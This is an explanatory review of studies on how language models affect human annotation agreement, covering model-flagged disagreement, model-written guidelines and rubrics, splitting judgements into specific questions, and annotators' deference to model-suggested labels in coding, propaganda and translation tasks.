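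Using different models appears to be a safer way to find texts that divide people than running one model many times, which Bibal and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Nakamura and colleagues ran each of seven open models ten times on the same texts, with settings that allowed the answers to vary. GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41% of the texts the authors disagreed on and 11% of the others, so its inconsistency helped identify disagreement. Gemma 3 27B changed its answer on only 2% and 1%, so a team relying on repeated runs of Gemma would have missed nearly all the texts that divided the authors.

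Disagreement among models does not show whether the rule or the text is unclear, so someone still has to read the flagged texts. Nakamura and colleagues tried to predict disagreement from six text features, including rare words, negation and ambiguous pronouns. Only length had a statistically significant association with disagreement among people. They suspect that difficulty depends on how a particular passage relates to a particular rule. The island-state speech fits this explanation, because its language is clear and only the boundary of "climate security" is in doubt.

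Models can also agree with one another on an interpretation that people reject. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (Van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases by comparing five language models with a human expert on a checklist of 21 yes-or-no questions. The checklist covers how fully a study reports a latent trajectory analysis, a statistical method that groups people by how they change over time. One question was whether a study included plots for each statistical model it had tested. The language models often answered "yes" after finding a single plot, while the expert required plots for every statistical model. Average agreement with the expert on this question was only about 10%. The language models therefore mostly gave the same answer, and comparing them only with one another would have revealed little.

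The language models' written reasons helped show what was wrong with the questions. Another item asked whether a study reported the size of each group for all the statistical models tested. The language models often found the sizes for some statistical models and answered "yes" without checking the rest. The revised checklist has separate questions about the final statistical model and about all those tested. This distinction would help human readers too.

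On 38 studies of post-traumatic stress, Fleiss' kappa among five models and one set of human ratings rose from 0.41 with the original checklist to 0.60 with the revised one. Ten of the 15 possible pairs consist of two models and none consists of two people, so the increase does not measure whether two people would agree more. Van der Kuil and colleagues also removed four questions, including the one about plots, and converted the existing human answers to fit the new checklist instead of having people answer it again. Part of the increase may therefore come from dropping difficult questions. Even a real gain among models might not carry over to people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics increased consensus among model judges but not their agreement with humans.

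### When models write the guidelines

Published guidelines are often poor, so a model does not have to write very good ones to improve on them. In *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024) collected 227 sets of guidelines for people who evaluate computer-generated text, taken from papers presented at language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2022. Trained students found at least one flaw in 77.09% of the sets. They also found flaws in more than half of the 239 sets that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote for similar tasks.

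The most common flaws in both the published guidelines and those written by GPT-3.5-Turbo were ambiguous definitions and unclear rating scales. The published guidelines more often ignored edge cases or assumed knowledge that an evaluator might lack, while the model's rules were more often needlessly rigid or complicated. The model did best when people gave it structured prompts that named the qualities to evaluate, such as fluency or relevance.

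A lower rate of flaws does not necessarily mean higher agreement. Ruan and colleagues asked students to inspect the guidelines, but nobody labelled the same texts with both kinds of guidelines. Some of the flaws also have little to do with agreement. For example, guidelines that fail to address the privacy of the people who wrote the texts have an ethical problem, but two evaluators following them could still give identical ratings.

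Ruan and colleagues also tested how well models detect flaws in guidelines, and recommended prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. They advise teams to check their guidelines this way before an evaluation begins. Such a check could catch a missing definition with little effort, though it may overlook a rule that is clear but wrong.

One direct comparison appears to favour guidelines written by people. Koyuturk, Theophilou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines*, taught 107 people to write better prompts for ChatGPT. Each participant received one of three sets of advice: one the researchers developed for the task, one based on published prompt patterns, or one ChatGPT generated. Annotators then judged whether the prompts followed the advice. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.853 for the researchers'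 set, 0.741 for the published patterns and 0.703 for ChatGPT's set.

Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that the AI-generated guidelines may have been less clear or specific. But the three sets gave different advice, so the annotators were answering different questions. They could see fairly easily whether a prompt assigned ChatGPT a role, as one of the published patterns recommends, whereas they had to judge how far it had "clarity and specificity", one of ChatGPT's four recommendations. A fair test of whether authorship affects agreement would have ChatGPT and a person each write rules for identifying the same feature.

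The comparison is also very small, with 12 prompts and two annotators for each. If the annotators judged every prompt on all four of ChatGPT's recommendations, they made 48 pairs of judgements. If "yes" and "no" were also about equally common, one more disagreement would lower kappa by about 0.04, which is roughly the gap between ChatGPT's set and the published patterns. The larger gap between ChatGPT's set and the researchers' own would amount to about four disagreements.

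Researchers can also use models to help decide which labels a project needs. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use*, used Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku to propose labels for what teachers ask an AI assistant to do. Researchers reviewed the proposals, merged overlapping labels and made the final decisions. Three people with knowledge of education then applied the resulting codebook of 67 labels to new messages.

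These annotators could give a message several labels, so Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Jaccard similarity. This is the number of labels two people both chose divided by the number either of them chose. If one person chooses "planning" and "assessment" and another chooses "planning" and "feedback", they share one of three labels, so the similarity is 0.33. Across the 289 messages that all three annotators labelled, the average similarity between pairs was 0.52. This figure is not corrected for chance, so it is not comparable with a kappa of 0.52.

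Agreement rose over three rounds of practice and discussion. Most remaining disagreements involved labels with similar meanings, which are hard to avoid in a list of 67. Without a human-written codebook for the same messages, we can't tell whether the models made agreement easier or harder. The annotators also added five missing labels, including ones for classroom management and foreign-language teaching. The models had processed far more material than the annotators read, but the new messages came from a later period, so some of the gaps may reflect changes in how teachers used the assistant.

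Newer research often leaves out human annotators. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), for example, adapts the usual cycle of labelling, measuring and revising to models that do the labelling. This may produce better instructions for models, but it does not test whether those instructions raise agreement among people.

### Separating the rules, the author and the practice

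Agreement could change because the guidelines are clearer, because a model wrote them, or because annotators have practised on the same texts, and most of these studies combine at least two of these factors. The crowd experiment by Nakamura and colleagues comes closest to isolating clearer guidelines. Its workers had no earlier round to learn from, yet their alpha rose by 0.31, close to the authors' gain of 0.37. The 0.06 difference does not measure the effect of practice, because the two groups also differed in expertise and labelled different numbers of texts. But the similar gains make it unlikely that practice explains most of the authors' improvement.

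There is much weaker evidence that agreement rises because a model wrote the guidelines. GPT-5.5 drafted the guidelines in the Cold War task, but agreement rose after a person revised them. Bibal and colleagues gave people guidelines that a model had revised and found almost no overall change in agreement. Neither study tested both a human revision and a model revision of the same guidelines on people, so neither can show whether the author matters.

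Practice can raise agreement because annotators learn things that nobody writes down, and this can look like an improvement in the guidelines. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) treats this learning as useful, and describes people who help revise the guidelines and reach high agreement as "annotation experts" for that task. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) argues instead that if annotators need training, the guidelines have gaps, and teams should add the missing knowledge to the text. The second approach is safer for a project that plans to recruit more annotators later, because new annotators can read an added rule even though they missed the discussions behind it.

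The missing comparison, between guidelines revised by a person and guidelines revised by a model, could also measure the effect of practice. New annotators would label the same texts twice, using the original guidelines first. In the second round, a random third would keep the original, another third would use the person's revision, and the rest would use the model's. Any gain in agreement among those who kept the original would show the effect of practice, and the additional gain with the person's revision would show the effect of clearer guidelines. The person and the model would need to work from the same examples of disagreement and under the same length limit, so that neither had an advantage unrelated to authorship.

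## Do annotators agree more when a judgement is split into specific questions?

Clearer guidelines can settle what a label means, but they help less with a task such as "choose the better answer", where annotators may weigh several qualities differently in reaching one verdict. *LMUnit* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) puts agreement in early chatbot preference data at 65% to 75%. Random choices between two answers would agree 50% of the time.

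Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot how much parental leave they can take and when they have to apply. The policy allows 16 weeks after a year of service, and employees must apply eight weeks ahead. Answer A gives the 16 weeks and the one-year condition in two sentences but leaves out the deadline. Answer B is a neatly organised page with the deadline, the steps for applying, the location of the form and a contact, but it lists 20 weeks of leave and omits the one-year condition. An annotator who cares most about accuracy will choose A, while one who values completeness or layout will choose B. An annotator who doesn't check the policy will probably choose B too.

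Now suppose they all have to answer five questions first:

| Question | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Does it give the correct amount of leave, 16 weeks? | Yes | No |
| Does it mention the one-year condition? | Yes | No |
| Does it give the eight-week deadline? | No | Yes |
| Does the policy support every claim in it? | Yes | No |
| Does it explain how to apply? | No | Yes |

Every annotator now has to check the amount of leave, so fewer will miss the error. If they then choose the answer with more passes, the questions also determine how much each feature counts. Layout doesn't count, and the wrong number of weeks counts twice because it fails both the first and fourth questions. A wins 3–2. But with two more questions, one about the form and one about the contact, B wins 4–3. Annotators could agree perfectly with either set of questions, even though the added questions would change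 their choice from A to B.

Explicit weights make the result depend less on how many questions the author happens to write about each quality. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, score an answer as follows:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. The weight $w_i$ runs from −5 to 5, with negative values for faults. If the question about the correct amount of leave has a weight of 5 and the others have a weight of 1, A scores 7/9 and B scores 2/9 on the five questions, and A scores 7/11 and B scores 4/11 on the seven.

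### The LMUnit experiment

LMUnit is a model that scores chatbot answers against specific questions, which its developers call "unit tests" after the small checks programmers write for software. In an experiment that did not use the model, Saad-Falcon and colleagues asked 15 experienced annotators to choose between answers to 20 queries. One group simply chose the answer they preferred. Another first assessed each answer against the same five-point quality specification for every query. The third first answered four to eight questions written for the particular query, which checked whether the answers were accurate and supported by the documents the system had retrieved.

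| | Free preference | Quality specification | Query-specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| "Agreement overall" | 71% | 80% | 86% |
| Queries with full agreement | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Queries with high disagreement | 12 | 7 | 5 |

A graph caption in the paper gives the improvements as 48% and 20%, but these are differences in kappa (0.52 minus 0.04 and 0.52 minus 0.32), not percentages.

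Saad-Falcon and colleagues do not define "agreement overall", but judging from the other rows, it appears to be the average size of the majority rather than the share of annotator pairs that agree. With five people in each group, a query can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the majority is 100%, 80% or 60%. In the free-preference group, three queries had full agreement, 12 had high disagreement (presumably 3–2) and the remaining five must have split 4–1, which gives an average majority of exactly 71%. The same calculation gives exactly 80% and 86% for the other groups.

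On this measure, five people flipping coins would average about 69%, so 71% is barely better than chance. Converted to agreement between pairs of annotators, the three figures become 54%, 67% and 77%. Together with the published kappas, these imply chance agreement of about 52% in every group, so a change in the mix of labels does not explain the gain. The free-preference group's 54% is also well below the 65% to 75% in early preference data, which left more room for improvement than a typical project would have.

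Twenty queries are enough to show that the query-specific questions raise agreement more than free preference does, but not that they raise it more than the general specification. A rough calculation from the reconstructed splits puts the gain over free preference at 23 percentage points, give or take 15, and the gain over the specification at 10 points, give or take 16. This calculation ignores differences between the groups of people, and the paper does not mention random assignment. The specification accounts for more than half the rise in kappa. A team has to write it only once, whereas the 20 queries required between 80 and 160 specific questions.

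### Who wrote the questions

Four experienced annotators wrote the questions, so the experiment supports the use of specific questions but gives no evidence about questions written by a model. It is unclear whether these four were also in the group that later answered them. If so, most of that group already knew what each question was meant to identify, and new annotators might agree less.

Annotators were free to ignore the questions when they made their final choice, but 89% of the time they chose the answer that had passed more of them. This suggests that the questions influenced their decisions. Much of the agreement may therefore come from what the four authors chose to ask, as in the parental-leave example. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did not check the final choices against a separate reference label, so the experiment cannot show whether the annotators agreed on better answers.

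An overall score sometimes seems to reflect more than the number of specific questions an output passes. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) analysed existing ratings from three experts, who had given chatbot outputs an overall score and answered yes-or-no questions about them. It compared the ranking by overall score with the ranking by number of passes. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.53. The overall scores must therefore have reflected something else as well, such as how much each failure mattered or qualities that no question covered. A team that replaces overall scores with questions may lose that information.

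### When splitting lowers agreement

Another way to split a judgement is to rate a text one sentence at a time. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six physicians and 300 answers to patients' questions, some written by physicians and others by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated each answer, both as a whole and sentence by sentence, with up to six sentences per answer. All the criteria came from a codebook the researchers developed.

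Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 when annotators rated whole answers to about 0.9 when they rated sentences, but agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. The effect on agreement about whether the answer communicated risks depended on how the researchers combined the sentence ratings. These figures are Randolph's kappas, which correct for chance agreement using only the number of options, so they are not comparable with the Fleiss' kappas in the LMUnit experiment.

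Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a single claim against medical knowledge, whereas the relevance of a sentence depends on the rest of the answer. A missing warning is even harder to judge, because there is no sentence to mark. Rating by sentence also took longer, about 460 seconds per answer instead of 240, although rating only three sentences gave similar results with much less work.

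The questions in the LMUnit experiment avoid part of this problem because they split the judgement but not the answer. For example, "Does it give the deadline?" asks about completeness, and an annotator can settle it by searching the full text. Splitting probably helps most when annotators can point to the answer to each question. Similarly, in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), criteria that required physics instructors to weigh several parts of a student's reasoning together were harder to score consistently.

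If two answers both pass every question, annotators may agree on all the questions and still have to choose between the answers on some other basis. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case with a model as the judge. Two answers about drinking water met every criterion, so the model introduced a consideration of its own to break the tie. Two human annotators could easily introduce different considerations.

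### How model-written criteria affect agreement between models and people

Writing questions by hand for every query is slow, so having a model write them is appealing. Most research on such questions measures whether a model's grades for answers match people's grades. This provides little evidence about whether people would agree with one another, because two people may interpret a question the same way while a model interprets it differently.

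Sharma and colleagues provide the clearest warning against letting a model expand criteria. Their benchmark has 2,593 human-written criteria for grading long research reports produced by AI systems. In one test, a language model rewrote the criteria, adding qualifiers and examples. The researchers used macro F1 to measure how well a model grader's verdicts matched those of human experts. Each verdict ("satisfied" or "not satisfied") has its own F1 score, which combines how often the experts agreed when the grader gave that verdict with how often the grader agreed when the experts gave it. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores.

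With the original criteria, macro F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on which system had written the reports, but it fell to between 0.51 and 0.56 with the expanded criteria. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two verdicts were equally common, so the expansion removed most of the agreement beyond chance. Adding short examples to the human-written criteria raised macro F1 by 0.01 to 0.03.

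Sharma and colleagues think the expansion shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. There is no mention of the experts grading again, so they may have used the original text while the model used the expanded one. If so, the shift would explain the drop, and the result shows that the model changed what the criteria required. Two people who both used the expanded text might still agree with each other, though perhaps on a stricter standard than intended.

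Splitting a judgement does not reliably bring models closer to people either. Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on student essays and on chatbot outputs that had to follow instructions, again using existing human ratings. On the instruction task, Kendall's tau between model and human ratings was as follows:

| How the model rated the output | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
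| One overall score | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Specific questions, each in a separate prompt | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Specific questions, all in one prompt | 0.17 | 0.17 |

When the models received all the questions together, they tended strongly to answer "yes". Huynh and colleagues attribute this to a form of confirmation bias, in which an early impression carries over to later answers. People may do the same when they complete a checklist on one page, which would make their answers less independent than they seem.

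On the essays, splitting the judgement tended to help more when the original overall rubric was complicated than when it was simple. Adding context and three sample essays and asking about each quality separately usually brought GPT-4o closer to the human scores. For Llama, asking separately mattered more than adding the examples. The essay comparison is noisy because the overall and separate human scores came from different datasets with partly different criteria.

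How often model judges agree with experts also depends on the type of question. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), they agreed 78% to 84% of the time on whether a research plan addressed the stated requirements, but 50% to 66% of the time on whether its execution was clear.

Newer methods try to filter out poor criteria before anyone uses them. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft five sets of criteria, then tests each criterion on answers from a stronger and a weaker model. A criterion's score is the stronger model's pass rate minus the weaker model's. A criterion that every answer passes scores zero and does not help to separate them, while a negative score suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing. The method keeps the set with the highest average score, looks for missing requirements and removes criteria that score below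 −0.10 or that an evasive answer could satisfy. The resulting rankings of answers matched those from expert-written criteria 9% better than the best competing method's did. But a model applied both the generated and the expert-written criteria, so this result also does not show whether people would agree more.

### When people use a model's questions

Zhang and colleagues asked two annotators with experience of evaluating language systems to compare 100 pairs of answers, using criteria written by people and criteria written by a Gemini model. The annotators chose the reference answer 92% of the time with the human-written criteria and 61% of the time with Gemini's, where guessing would give 50%.

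The human-written criteria had an advantage, since two people drafted each set independently and a senior reviewer merged the drafts. The researchers had also selected pairs in which the worse answer could look better, for example because it was longer or better formatted. Nobody judged the pairs without criteria, so the test cannot show whether Gemini's questions were worse than no criteria.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the two annotators agreed, and agreement can be inferred from accuracy only when accuracy is high. If 92% is the annotators' average accuracy, they agreed on at least 84% of the pairs. An average of 61% is compatible with any agreement from 22% to 100%. In that case, the annotators may have found Gemini's questions confusing and chosen differently, or both may have followed the questions to the same wrong answer.

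One of the paper's examples shows how the latter could happen. A user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria require the answer to point out that the rate is missing, ask the user for it and avoid calculating from a guess. The model-written criteria require correct arithmetic under whatever rate the answer assumes. One answer asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a total. Annotators who faithfully applied the model's criteria would all prefer the answer with the invented rate.

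## What happens when annotators see the model's suggested label?

A model can also suggest a label, which the annotator can accept or replace. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how often people accept such suggestions. In their preregistered experiment, 410 crowd workers produced more than 7,000 annotations.

The main texts were 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about the Covid-19 pandemic. Community workers had written a codebook of 20 labels for these conversations. One label marks an employer's influence on a health decision, for example, and another marks an unmet need in the community. An excerpt can have several labels or none. Five people labelled each excerpt in each of four conditions, and nobody took part in more than one condition:

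- no suggestions (the control group);
- a line below the excerpt that read "Suggested tags:", followed by GPT-4's labels;
- the same line, but with the wording "Suggested tags from AI:";
- GPT-4's labels already highlighted among the answer options.

The researchers repeated the plain text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B. They repeated it again with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston, using a codebook of 41 labels.

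### How far the labels moved

For each excerpt, Schroeder and colleagues calculated what share of the model's labels the annotators had also chosen. They started with labels that at least three of the five people had chosen, then applied stricter thresholds:

| People who chose the label | GPT-4's labels, not shown | GPT-4's labels, shown | Llama's labels, shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
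| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing GPT-4's suggestions. Full consensus was highest, at 38%, when the labels were already highlighted. Telling people the suggestions came from AI made little difference, since all three displays were within six points of each other at the majority threshold.

A majority vote exaggerates how often individuals accepted the suggestions. If five people each independently accept a suggestion 70% of the time, a majority accepts it 84% of the time. The three thresholds imply that individual workers chose roughly 65% to 78% of GPT-4's labels when they could see them, and 30% to 54% when they could not.

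Workers took longer when they saw suggestions. They spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions, 66 seconds with highlighted labels and 78 or 79 seconds with GPT-4's labels as text. Part of the increase may come from an extra question that asked them to rate the suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better.

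They also passed the attention checks about as often as the control group. The failure rate across all conditions was 11.6%. However, the checks on the New York excerpts used labels on which at least 13 of 15 people had agreed in a preliminary exercise. These easy cases can catch workers who don't read the text, but not workers who read it and then defer to the model on hard cases.

The suggestions could change the conclusions of a study that used these labels. One label marks speakers who considered data or research when deciding about vaccination. Without suggestions, the majority applied it to 4 of the 200 excerpts, which made it the rarest of three personal motives. With GPT-4's suggestions as text, the count was 19, level with the wish to get back to normal. (The exact counts may be unreliable. An appendix lists only 12 excerpts to which GPT-4 gave this label, too few to fit the other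 published figures.)

The count of 4 may be wrong. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels, so they compared the assisted labels with those of unassisted crowd workers, who may overlook a passing mention when they have 20 labels to look for. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring speakers' characteristics from text, for example, annotators missed that "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") suggests a vegetarian speaker, but the model identified it. Some of the 15 additional excerpts may be corrections of this kind, and in others people may have deferred to a doubtful suggestion.

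### Did annotators agree more with one another?

Schroeder and colleagues argue that showing several annotators the same suggestions inherently raises agreement. They do not report kappa or alpha for the groups that saw suggestions. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha only in the preliminary exercise, where agreement was low to medium, depending on the label.

This is likely, but the overlap figures do not prove it. The overlap measure counts a label as zero when all five annotators leave it unticked, even though they agree perfectly. In the control group, 60% of GPT-4's labels failed to win a majority. Pairs of annotators would have agreed on 84% of GPT-4's labels if nobody had chosen any of those, and on 48% if two people had chosen each of them. The same calculation for the groups that saw GPT-4's labels gives a range of about 62% to 80%, entirely within the control group's range.

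Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, measured agreement with and without suggestions. Three annotators read tweets containing Russian propaganda and chose the main technique in each, such as an appeal to fear, and its broader category. Without help, all three chose the same category for 28% of the tweets and the same technique for 8%. In a second study, annotators saw the passages that Llama 3.3 70B had picked out, with a suggested technique for each. Full agreement rose to 62% for categories and 48% for techniques, and agreement between the annotators' labels and the model's had a kappa of 0.84.

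The task was also easier, because people no longer had to find the relevant passages. Some of the gain may therefore come from people looking at the same part of the tweet rather than copying the suggested technique. The researchers could have tested this by highlighting the passages for one group without naming any technique.

Suggestions had less effect on agreement in a small check reported in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025). Two annotators corrected a model's yes-or-no labels for the emotions in 40 short texts and agreed on 70% to 80% of them. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. With two people and so few texts, the check could easily have missed a moderate effect.

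### Scoring a model on labels it influenced

If annotators have seen a model's answers, using their labels to test that model is partly circular. Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect by scoring GPT-4's labels twice, first against the control group's majority labels and then against those of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. For each of the 20 labels, they calculated an F1 score, which is higher when GPT-4's labels match the majority labels more closely.

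GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79, and Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when its own suggestions had influenced the reference labels. The models' answers were the same in both calculations, so the whole gain came from changing the reference labels. GPT-4's score on a label about trust in community organisations rose from 0.28 to 0.82. A team with only the labels made by annotators who saw suggestions might conclude that GPT-4 was good enough to work alone.

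The suggestions may have helped people find the right labels, which would make 0.79 the fairer score. To help settle this, the researchers could score GPT-4 against the labels of people who had seen *Llama's* suggestions. If both models had helped people find the same right answers, GPT-4 should still score close to 0.79. If people had mostly copied Llama, GPT-4's score should be closer to 0.62, the agreement between the two models' labels.

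Until someone runs such a check, it is safer to have people label the test set without suggestions, even if they use suggestions for the training data.

### Do experts resist suggestions better?

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, had four experts in international policy analyse transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. In the first stage, the experts drew up a list of topics. Two of them received GPT-4's proposed list, and mostly merged or removed its topics instead of adding their own. They had 12 topics between them, while the two who worked unaided had 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, which included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, such as policing and surveillance.

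In the second stage, each expert assigned these topics to the paragraphs of two new transcripts, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Choi and colleagues compared the experts' choices with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which they give as a percentage. The average rose from 43.9% to 71.5%, or from about 0.44 to 0.72 on the usual scale. Average speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute. The individual results vary a great deal:

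| Expert | Kappa with GPT-4, unaided | Kappa with GPT-4, with suggestions | Words per minute, unaided | Words per minute, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | left out | left out |

Choi and colleagues left the fourth expert out of the speed comparison because of repeated interruptions, but kept this person in the kappa comparison, where this expert's change was the largest. Without the fourth expert, average kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.67. The third expert accounts for much of the increase in speed, working at 330 words a minute, which is faster than most people read even when they aren't assigning topics. This expert's kappa with the model hardly changed.

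The researchers report a very small p-value for the rise in kappa, but their test treats the paragraphs as independent even though only four people labelled them. The better evidence is that all four experts' labels moved towards the model's, and that on each of the four transcripts the expert who saw suggestions labelled more like the model than the expert who did not.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the experts anchored on the suggestions. The design shows that the suggestions changed the experts' choices, but the study had no independent reference for judging whether those choices got worse. The study also can't show whether the experts agreed more with one another, because no two of them labelled the same transcript in the same setting.

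The experts seem to have followed GPT-4 about as often as the crowd workers did. They chose 71% of its suggested labels, within the range of 65% to 78% estimated above for individual crowd workers. Unaided, the experts had chosen 44% of GPT-4's labels, also within the range for unaided crowd workers. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it provides no evidence that expertise reduced the model's influence.

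### Suggestions trained on experts' labels

Label suggestions raised both agreement and accuracy in an experiment that predates chat models. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 social science students to label whether tweets supported government measures against the pandemic, rejected them, mentioned them neutrally or were unrelated to them.

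Four researchers had already labelled 200 tweets and settled their disagreements. Beck, Lee and colleagues used these tweets to train a German version of BERT, an earlier kind of language model that researchers adapt to a task with labelled examples. They randomly assigned the students to three groups of seven. The first group saw no suggestions, and the second saw the trained model's suggestions in both rounds. The third group also saw suggestions, but from the second round the model was also trained on each student's labels.

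| | No suggestions | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa, round 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Fleiss' kappa, round 2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy, round 1 | 74% | 90% | 84% |
| Accuracy, round 2 | 68% | 92% | 82% |

In round 1, both assisted groups saw suggestions from the same expert-trained model, yet their kappas differed by 0.14, which suggests how much results can vary between groups this small. Both groups still did better than the students without suggestions.

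These figures come from 60 tweets for which the researchers had reference labels. The tweets were among the 200 that the researchers had used to develop the model. The fixed group's suggestions were right for 97% of the 60 tweets, but the model was right for only 68% of expert-labelled tweets held out from training. A student who accepted every suggestion unread would have scored 97%, while the fixed group averaged 91%. (One student did accept almost every suggestion, in less than a second per tweet, and the researchers removed that student's labels.) The experiment therefore shows that good suggestions help, but trusting the model too much could hardly lower anyone's accuracy score in this test.

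Students accepted 73% and 72% of the fixed model's suggestions in the two rounds, and 68% and 69% of the updated model's. Many of their corrections look sensible. The model often labelled a tweet as a comment on government measures because it contained the word "measures", as in a post about Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit. Students in the fixed-model group changed "comment" to "unrelated" 99 times. But most of the tweets had no reference labels, so nobody can count the wrong suggestions that students accepted.

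Beck, Lee and colleagues also trained new models on each group's labels, leaving out the 60 control tweets. The models trained on assisted labels matched the experts' labels at least as well as those trained on unassisted labels. This suggests that assistance also improved the students' labels on the other tweets, at least if the aim is to reproduce the experts' judgements.

### Translations with errors already marked

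People who evaluate machine translation often mark the errors in a translation and then score it as a whole. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 mark likely errors in advance. Professional translators could delete, change or add marks, and then scored each translation from 0 to 100 without a suggested score from the model.

Zouhar and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which shows how similarly two people rank the translations. Agreement on scores calculated from the marks rose from 0.327 to 0.671, which they attribute to the shared starting marks. Agreement on scores that people assigned directly rose from 0.376 to 0.533. Translators who repeated the task two months later were also more consistent with their own earlier scores when they had starting marks (0.486, compared with 0.222 without them).

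Zouhar and colleagues think the error marks prepare annotators to give better scores. They argue that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, does not explain the gain because annotators chose the scores themselves. But the marks can influence a score without suggesting a number, which weakens their argument. When annotators had GPT-4's help, translations had an average of 1.63 marked errors instead of 0.45, and the average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7. Two annotators who start from the same marks may give similar scores even if the marks are wrong.

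There is some evidence that the scores improved. Assisted scores correlated slightly better with separate professional annotations (0.29) than unassisted scores did (0.24).

To test for automation bias directly, the researchers planted errors that GPT-4's marks did not cover. One sentence about a postponed meeting, for example, ended in "squirrels are never". Translators who relied on the marks should have missed more of these errors than translators working alone:

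| | Without GPT-4's marks | With GPT-4's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator marked the planted error | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged version scored lower than the original | 86% | 76% |

Translators who saw the model's marks found more of the planted errors than those who didn't, but their scores reflected the damage less often. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that automation bias is low. That may be right for conspicuous nonsense, but a fluent mistranslation would be a harder test. The planted errors also seem to have reduced the translators' trust in the model. They accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the one just after.

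Annotators may also accept a false mark on a correct passage. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, added random false marks to other people's genuine ones and asked professional translators to revise the result. On average, the translators left 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 25% in English-to-German ones. Individual translators varied widely. One kept 79% of the false marks, while half of the translators in the same language pair kept 13.5% or fewer.

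The translators left about 48% of the error marks from two automatic systems unchanged, compared with 62% to 67% of the marks from other translators, even though nobody told them where the marks had come from. One system used GPT-4, and the other used a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained for the task. The translators also marked many errors that the systems had missed.

Riley and colleagues then compared the results with reference annotations that other translators had made and revised without machine help. Starting from automatic marks brought people closer to this reference in nearly every comparison. Shared suggestions cannot explain the improvement, because the reference translators had not seen the automatic marks. The improvement is therefore stronger evidence of quality than higher agreement among people who all started from the same marks.

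The circularity problem also arises in translation. GPT-4 produced one of the competing sets of translations, and that set ranked first in both GPT-4's automatic ratings and the assisted human ratings. Zouhar and colleagues warn that their method may favour systems built on the model that marks the errors, and propose using two different models to mark errors.

### Which wrong suggestions do people catch?

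In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted several kinds of error in a task with objectively correct answers. They showed 2,784 crowd workers ten tables from company reports, each with a value for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI". The researchers had chosen these values themselves, and workers had to decide whether each one was correct.

Workers caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the value came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the definitions. The study had no group without suggestions, so the low figure may reflect the difficulty of the rules as much as trust in the AI. On one table, workers needed specialist knowledge to see that the suggested value was *correct*, and only 21% accepted it.

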